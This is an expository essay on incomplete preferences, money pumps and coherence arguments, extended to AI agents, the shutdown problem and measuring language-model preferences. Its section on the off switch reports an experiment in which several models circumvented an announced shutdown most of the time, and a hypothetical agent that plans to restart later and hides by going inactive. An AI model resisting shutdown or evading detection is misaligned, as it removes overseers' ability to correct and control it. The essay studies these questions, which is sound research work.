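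Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends correcting people's preferences. He distinguishes procedural from structural rationality and argues that a structural account can make sense of such corrections without supposing a rational agent inside the person. This seems a good reply to the complaint about psychology, since we can say that someone's beliefs contradict each other without supposing that a more logical person lives in her head.

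It is less useful to a defender of completeness. If the structural standard includes completeness, we still need an argument for including it. And even if the graduate ought to have a complete ranking, her present attitudes are consistent with several, so we can't correct her preferences by inferring which ranking she ought to have.

### Why would trade-offs be missing?

In *Economics without Preferences*, the economist Michael Mandler traces the confidence in complete preferences to an older theory of why people want things. Economists in the late nineteenth century, he says, thought that goods provide different amounts of a single benefit, pleasure. Anyone who can measure the pleasure she gets from each option can rank any two of them and say how much of one good would make up for losing a little of another.

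After the Second World War, economic theorists stopped relying on this psychology and used the axioms of completeness and transitivity instead. According to Mandler, this left them without an explanation of why a person should satisfy completeness. If goods don't provide different quantities of the same thing, people may have conflicting views about a trade-off and conclude that they can't compare their options. He doesn't think this is irrational, and he says it needn't result from complexity or missing information.

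Mandler (2025) gives a more formal account in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, a chapter of the book. A person may regard several utility functions as reasonable ways to make a decision, and when they conflict, she reaches no overall judgment. Suppose the graduate can defend valuing an hour of her free time at £10, and can equally well defend valuing it at £25. Three jobs would each add 500 hours of driving a year:

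- The first pays £1,000 more than her present job, or £2 for each hour of driving. Both values tell her to refuse.
- The second pays £15,000 more, or £30 an hour. Both values tell her to accept.
- The third pays £8,000 more, or £16 an hour. The two values disagree, and she has a gap.

She won't give up an hour for less than £25, but she'll pay no more than £10 to get one back. If she had a single utility function that valued each hour at £16, both amounts would be £16. Mandler thinks this kind of gap is common. He says people consistently report that a little more pollution would do far more harm than a little less would do good.

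Many economists see a bias towards the status quo here. Mandler thinks that people with no preference between their options should often stay put, because choosing arbitrarily could harm their own interests. The graduate faces this risk in the Single-Souring Money Pump, though Thornley's policy would protect her just as well as staying put would.

If Mandler is right about where gaps in preferences come from, an ideal reasoner needn't have complete preferences. One that cared only about pleasure, and could measure it exactly, could rank everything. The graduate could likewise rank pension schemes, because she wants only one thing from them. But if a reasoner wants both money and music, and nothing it cares about sets a rate of exchange between them, unlimited computation won't supply one. It would learn more precisely how much money and music each career offers, but might still have no preference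 between the careers.

A defender of completeness can answer that there is always a correct rate of exchange, and that a perfect reasoner would find it. But this is a claim about what reasons there are for wanting things, so someone who thinks that reasoning is only a means of satisfying preferences can't easily make it.

### Ideal standards and bounded ones

Other theories of rationality start from an agent's limits. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon thought that people with limited time and knowledge can reasonably satisfice, that is, decide what would be good enough and take the first option that qualifies. Suppose the graduate wants at least £28,000 a year and work that she doesn't dread. She can accept the clarinettist's job as soon as somebody offers it, without comparing it with law. Satisficing requires her to sort jobs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but not to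 rank the acceptable ones.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a different standard, bounded optimality, which applies to an agent's program rather than to each of the agent's choices. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. If two phone contracts can't differ by more than £2 a year and comparing them would take an hour, the best program for a busy person may well leave them unranked.

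Bounded optimality can explain why a limited agent leaves some comparisons unmade, but it can't show that an agent without those limits would have gaps in its preferences. The theory needs a way to score programs, and Russell uses expected utility, which assumes a complete ranking of the results, even if the agent never works it out. If the scoring itself had gaps, there might be no best program, only several that no other program beats.

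The two sides of the dispute often rely on different standards. Aumann's example of overly complex choices involves a person with limited reasoning ability, while the first commenter on LessWrong had an ideal reasoner in mind. Gustafsson applies his norm to limited people too, which is why he needs the calculator. But the agents in his money pumps have full foresight, so their losses aren't due to errors in calculation.

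The second commenter's argument mixes the standards for ideal reasoners and for agents with limited resources. The remark that an agent may decide not to waste resources on revising its preferences makes most sense if those resources are scarce. If thinking took the graduate no effort, even a tiny chance of meeting the recruiter might be reason enough to fill the gap in her preferences. But she could also follow Thornley's policy without effort, and that would protect her without a new preference. The claim that reasoning is a means to fulfilling preferences doesn't depend on scarcity, so it applies to ideal reasoners too.

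### What could experiments on people show?

Nobody can put an ideal reasoner in a laboratory, but an experimenter can look for gaps in people's preferences and see whether they close after more thought. A subject who says "I don't mind" might have a gap or be indifferent, so the experimenter needs a way to tell which. There are several possible designs:

- Sweeten one option slightly, as in the test with the graduate's extra pound.
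- Let subjects pay a small fee to postpone the choice. An indifferent subject has nothing to gain by waiting, but one with a gap may hope to form a preference.
- Let subjects hand the choice to a coin, and then sweeten one option. A subject who was indifferent should now take the sweetened option, so one who still wants the coin probably has a gap.
- Make some subjects choose and let others decline. If those who may decline make more consistent choices, the other group may have been choosing without preferences.

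Each design can give misleading results. People might use a coin because they enjoy it, or decline to choose because they're bored. A test that lets subjects pay to postpone a choice could miss gaps in their preferences that more thought can't resolve, because a subject who is sure that more thought won't help has no reason to pay. Those gaps matter most for deciding what an ideal reasoner would be like.

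The results can also be interpreted in more than one way. Dietrich and colleagues point out that if we drop completeness as a requirement, we might see the same context-dependent choices as evidence of incomplete preferences instead of error.

If subjects report a preference after an hour's reflection, they may have discovered it, created it or simply felt that the experimenter wanted an answer. If they still have no preference, a defender of completeness can say that an hour wasn't long enough. Neither result would settle whether they ought to have one, because both only describe how people respond after reflection.

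An experiment could still cast doubt on the idea that reflection uncovers a hidden ranking. The experimenter could randomly split people who are stuck between two careers into two groups, asking one to imagine their regrets at sixty and the other an ordinary Tuesday. If the groups came to favour different careers, and nobody could find a mistake in either way of thinking, it would be hard to maintain that all of them had discovered a preference they already held.

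## Would a capable artificial agent come to have complete preferences?

Capable artificial agents might have complete preferences even if rationality doesn't require them, because training could favour such preferences or an agent could decide to fill gaps in its preferences. Capable agents might also lack complete preferences even if rationality requires them, since an agent can be very good at many things without being perfectly rational.

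### Avoidable losses

In 2007, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility theory from the assumption that a system has no vulnerabilities, ways of losing resources and getting nothing in return. Many writers on the risks of AI have since made similar claims. Thornley (2023) reconstructs their argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

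1. Certain theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So they will act as if they maximise expected utility.

Writers who accept the conclusion often add that such agents would probably seek power and resist attempts to shut them down.

Thornley checked the theorems that people cite for step 1 and found that none of them supports it.

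| Theorem | What it shows | Why it doesn't support step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | An agent maximises expected utility exactly when it satisfies the four axioms | It isn't about losses |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar results from different axioms | They aren't about losses |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent can be led into bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break certain rules | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
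| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It isn't about preferences or losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects losses with expected utility, but it doesn't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences. Omohundro's derivation has a similar problem. Thornley says Omohundro overlooked completeness and so treated any preferences without cycles as if they formed a single ranking.

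Money-pump arguments might support step 1 instead, but predicting how agents will choose requires different premises from saying how they should choose. Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent's choice doesn't depend on options it can no longer reach. A prediction requires the further assumption that advanced agents will actually choose this way. Thornley doubts that they will, since an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself against money pumps by never taking anything worse than an option it has turned down.

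### What the critics said

The discussion of Thornley's post was partly about words. A commenter, habryka, objected that theorems about coherence obviously exist, and that hardly anyone Thornley quoted thought these theorems proved that every advanced AI must maximise expected utility. Thornley replied that he was denying the weaker claim that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

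Another reader proved a small theorem of roughly the right kind. It concerns an agent that puts a price on every switch from one state of the world to another. If nobody can make money by taking the agent through a series of switches that ends where it began, its preferences can't form a cycle. But as the reader acknowledged, an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences.

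Habryka also found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without it. Another commenter suggested three:

- a system that finds complete preferences too expensive to compute;
- a system that has learned to imitate human values, including the gaps;
- a system that does nothing when a situation is unlike its training.

More computing power might remove gaps of the first kind. It wouldn't obviously remove the others.

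Some critics thought that gaps in an agent's preferences don't matter if it behaves as if its preferences were complete. An agent that follows Thornley's policy has to remember which options it has turned down, and each refusal restricts its later choices. If it chooses A over B, it must afterwards act as if it preferred A to B−, a slightly worse version of B. It can still lack a preference between A and B, or between A and B+, a slightly better version. Thornley concedes that after a wide enough variety of choices, the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, but he adds that this might take a very long time or never happen.

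He denies that we can ignore what the agent cares about. Consider a machine that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares only about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to change. If it cares about the sequence of swaps, it may be getting what it wants. To predict whether it will change, we have to decide what its preferences are about. Once we have, we can also examine its behaviour for gaps in those preferences.

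A more practical worry is that the policy relies on memory. Keeping a record of rejected options takes resources that an agent with complete preferences could use for something else. But working out a complete ranking also takes resources, so it isn't clear which kind of agent would have the advantage.

### A committee orders pizza

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that capable agents could have incomplete preferences. His example was an agent that won't swap an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one. Nobody can exploit it, but no utility function over toppings describes its preferences.

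Wentworth models such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences. The committee accepts a swap only if no member objects. A large enough committee can model any consistent preferences, and the pizza example needs only two members. This resembles Evren's coalition, plus a rule that the committee keeps its current option unless every member agrees to switch.

Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the committee has a reason to complete its preferences. They imagine themselves, John and David, sharing a pizza. Each gives every topping a utility from 0 to 4:

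| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David share a pizza. Sometimes someone offers to swap it for another, and either of them can veto the swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

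They could do better by signing a contract in which each gives up his veto over one of these swaps. The pair would then have a complete ranking of the toppings: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both benefit depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they expect 30 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 60 separate chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they accept every offer, John gains 90 units of utility. David gains 60 from the first kind of swap and loses 60 from the second, so he has no reason to sign.

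Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. David tosses a coin when he signs, and gives up his veto only if it lands heads. On average, they make 30 swaps of each kind. They eat as much anchovy as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on 30 pizzas, and each of them gains 30.

The same trick should work for any agent that prefers A+ to A but has a gap between B and each of them. The graduate's preferences fit this pattern, with the two legal jobs as A and A+ and the clarinettist's job as B. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such gaps are unstable. On their view, an agent will keep committing itself to further preferences until it acts like a utility maximiser, because each commitment improves its prospects by its original standards.

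Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as intuitive rather than rigorous. The argument assumes that the subagents agree about which offers are likely and, oddly, that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process might do the planning instead. A commenter added that the trades need to be reversible and frequent. If the choice were between John's death and David's, for example, neither man could expect to be compensated next time.

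### Does the agent need a contract?

Thornley replied that the committee does badly only because of its veto rule. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent avoids any sequence of trades if another available sequence would be better on at least one of its utility functions and worse on none. An agent that follows this rule and foresees both offers will swap mushroom for anchovy. It may then stop or go on to pepperoni, because it has a gap between anchovy and pepperoni. Either way, it isn't left with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, and it needs neither a contract nor complete preferences to avoid this.

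If the agent doesn't foresee the second offer, it may keep the mushroom pizza and miss out. But then it doesn't know what it has missed, so Thornley sees no reason for it to change its preferences. He allows that a far-sighted designer might give a short-sighted agent complete preferences, but the designer could equally well leave the gaps in its preferences.

Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which offers will come. He thinks small decision trees are a poor model of the world, and that rules like Thornley's rely on their simplicity. Thornley responded by treating an uncertain offer as a lottery. If the agent would trade anchovy for pepperoni, and there is a 50% chance that someone will offer that trade, then taking the anchovy gives the agent an even chance of ending up with either pizza. The agent can compare this lottery with the mushroom pizza, and if it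 has no preference between them, it makes no mistake by choosing either.

This shows that no single choice need be a mistake, but Wentworth and Lorell's contract is a policy for many choices. One policy might be worse than another even if each choice it recommends is fine. In a simpler case, an agent will start with either A or B, with equal chances. Someone will then offer to swap what it has for the other plus a dollar. The agent has no preference between A and B, and adding a dollar to either doesn't give it one.

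If the agent plans to refuse the trade, it has an even chance of ending up with A or B. Planning to accept gives it the same chances plus a guaranteed extra dollar. But once it knows whether it has A or B, it won't prefer to trade.

This is the same problem as Hare's two boxes. An agent that ranks gambles by a set of utility functions prefers the plan to accept, whereas Bales and colleagues' criterion permits either plan. So whether gaps in an agent's preferences give it a reason to commit itself in advance depends partly on how it extends those preferences to gambles.

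The commitment also needn't complete the agent's preferences. The agent can promise to accept these two offers without deciding how A compares with B, or how either compares with anything else. From outside, the agent will look as if it values A and B within a dollar of each other, but only because of the offers it expected.

### Do choices gradually fill the gaps?

Even without a contract, an agent's own decision rule might gradually remove the gaps in its preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* includes several results about it for agents that use Dynamic Strong Maximality to choose between whole plans.

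Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows its decision tree. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will reach the hay. But it could just as well have gone to the water, and its preferences haven't changed. Petersen says the same about an agent that follows a plan. Its later choices may all be predictable, but only because it picked one of several acceptable plans at the start.

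This argument doesn't cover an agent that discovers choices it had never considered. Petersen proves that such an agent remains as free as before to pick any acceptable option if the new choices involve only options it already knew about. But new options can restrict it. Suppose an agent picks B over A+, expecting no further choices, and then learns that it can swap B for A. It has a preferential gap between A and B, but Petersen's extended rule forbids the swap because the agent could have had A+. The agent therefore acts as if it preferred B to A.

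Petersen shows that there is a limit to this effect. Sort the options into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many new choices turn up, there will be at least as many options that the agent can choose between freely as there are classes. Roughly speaking, the best option in each class stays open. (The proof leaves out chance events.)

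Many ordinary gaps don't fit this description. The graduate can't compare the original legal job with the clarinettist's, but she can compare both with a legal job that pays £50,000 more, so the three jobs can't be sorted into classes. Another of Petersen's results still applies to her. Her choice remains free when she can't compare any of the available options with each other and has never known of anything better than any of them. But the result doesn't establish how often she'll be in that position.

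Wentworth objected that Petersen's argument about known decision trees only moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks a plan at the start, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For practical purposes, he doesn't care whether the agent could have picked a different plan.

Petersen replied that we care about preferences because we want to predict what an agent will do next. If an agent picks B from A, A+ and B, we might infer that it prefers B to A+. But if it is offered the same three options again, it might take A+.

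Wentworth's objection has some mathematical support. Evren showed that if an agent can choose any lottery between its options, then under certain conditions every maximal choice also maximises some utility function. If the options are whole plans, an agent that can randomise between them will therefore pick one that maximises some utility function under those conditions. But the agent's preferences don't determine which function that is, so Petersen is right that we couldn't have predicted the plan from them.

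### Would a complete agent be simpler?

Another argument for expecting complete preferences appeals to simplicity rather than losses. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* suggested that expected utility maximisers may be a simple, natural kind of agent. Adding a gap about something trivial makes a maximiser's preferences incomplete, but it only makes the agent more complicated. If an agent has gaps but satisfies the other axioms, we can turn it into a maximiser by filling in the gaps. So people who build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it very well, will probably end up with something close to a maximiser.

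For an agent with incomplete preferences, there usually seems to be a complete agent of similar power. If a set of utility functions represents the first agent's preferences, we can build another agent that maximises just one of them. But that doesn't tell us which of the two agents a training process will produce. It might be easier for a system that learns from human behaviour to copy the gaps in our preferences than to invent an exchange rate between music and money.

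A complete agent and an incomplete one also won't always behave alike. In the discussion of Petersen's results, a commenter argued that we should just build the complete agent if it could have made the same choices as the incomplete one. But Petersen had already given an example in which the two could choose differently next. Suppose an agent with a gap between A+ and B picks B. We could explain this by saying it is indifferent between them. But an indifferent agent would then have to choose B+ over both A+ and B, while the agent with the gap might still take A+.

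Developers may have an incentive to make agents more coherent, as Grace says, but they may also have one to keep some gaps.

### Gaps and the off switch

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from what he calls the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes this as the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

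Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses its shutdown button and 4 if somebody does. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that somebody will press it, so its expected utility is 7. If it can reduce that chance to 10% by interfering with the button, its expected utility rises to 9.4, so it has a reason to interfere. If it preferred being shut down, it would have a reason to press the button itself. Thornley proves a general version of this result under six assumptions, including that the agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

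An agent that was indifferent between the two outcomes would have no reason to interfere. But any slight improvement to one outcome would end the indifference, whereas a preference gap can remain after such an improvement. Thornley therefore proposes agents that have ordinary preferences between futures in which they shut down at the same time, and gaps between futures in which they shut down at different times. These gaps sort the options into classes in the way Petersen's limit requires.

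The gaps aren't enough by themselves because, as Mira's marbles and matchsticks showed, an agent can lack a preference between each prize and what it has, yet still prefer a gamble on the prizes to what it has. Tampering with the button is a gamble of this kind, so Thornley adds a principle called Timestep Near-Dominance, which roughly requires that the agent doesn't mind shifting probability from one shutdown time to another.

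Wentworth worries that the agent might still first pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, then act to make sure nobody does. Another commenter imagines an agent that arranges to restart later in better conditions, then lets itself go inactive to avoid detection. Petersen thinks Thornley's further requirements deal with Wentworth's worry, but hadn't yet worked out formally how an agent would behave if it combined them with Dynamic Strong Maximality.

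Thorstad doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks of solving it. He argues that technical solutions have carried a high "safety tax" by making systems perform worse, and that we need much better evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe. He discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad notes that a team at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply or why they should.

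### Measuring the preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure whether language models have complete preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose each option.

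Mazeika and colleagues used a model's average confidence as a stand-in for completeness. Larger models answered more decisively, and more consistently when questions were presented in different ways. They interpret this as emerging completeness, though they acknowledge that decisive answers could still be randomly arranged.

Decisiveness and completeness are different things, however. Here are four ways a model might treat a pair of options:

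| Attitude to the pair | How the model answers | Confidence | Is the attitude compatible with completeness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | At random | Low | Yes |
| A gap | At random | Low | No |
| A gap | By a fixed habit | High | No |
| A strict preference | By its preference | High | Yes |

The forced choice gives a model no way to indicate that it can't compare the options. A model could therefore become more confident without filling any gaps in its preferences, just by acquiring firmer habits. It could also have complete preferences and low confidence, if it were indifferent between many of the options.

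The data on cycles are more informative. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would produce a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. A model with the graduate's preferences that answered at random whenever it had a gap would always take A+ over A, but a quarter of the time it would also take A over B and B over A+, forming a cycle. So if the largest models answered this way, at most about 4% of the sets could have followed the graduate's pattern. But a model that always favoured law when it had a gap would produce no cycles.

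Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a utility function could account for the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ, with a variance of σ². If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

They report that this fits larger models better. A good fit could be evidence against some gaps. Suppose we sweeten both options, and a language model chooses A+ over A, and B+ over B, 98% of the time. If every variance is 1, the averages in each pair must differ by about 2.9. A+'s lead over B and B+'s lead over A must then add up to about 5.8, so at least one is 2.9 or more. The formula therefore predicts that the language model will choose either A+ over B or B+ over A at least 98% of the time. If the legal and musical jobs have different variances,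 the figure can fall as low as about 93%.

A language model that had a gap and answered at random would choose each of those options about half the time, so the formula would fit its answers badly. To look for gaps this way, researchers would need to include slightly better versions of both options among the outcomes they test. They would also need to vary the wording and order enough to disrupt any habit the model uses to break ties.
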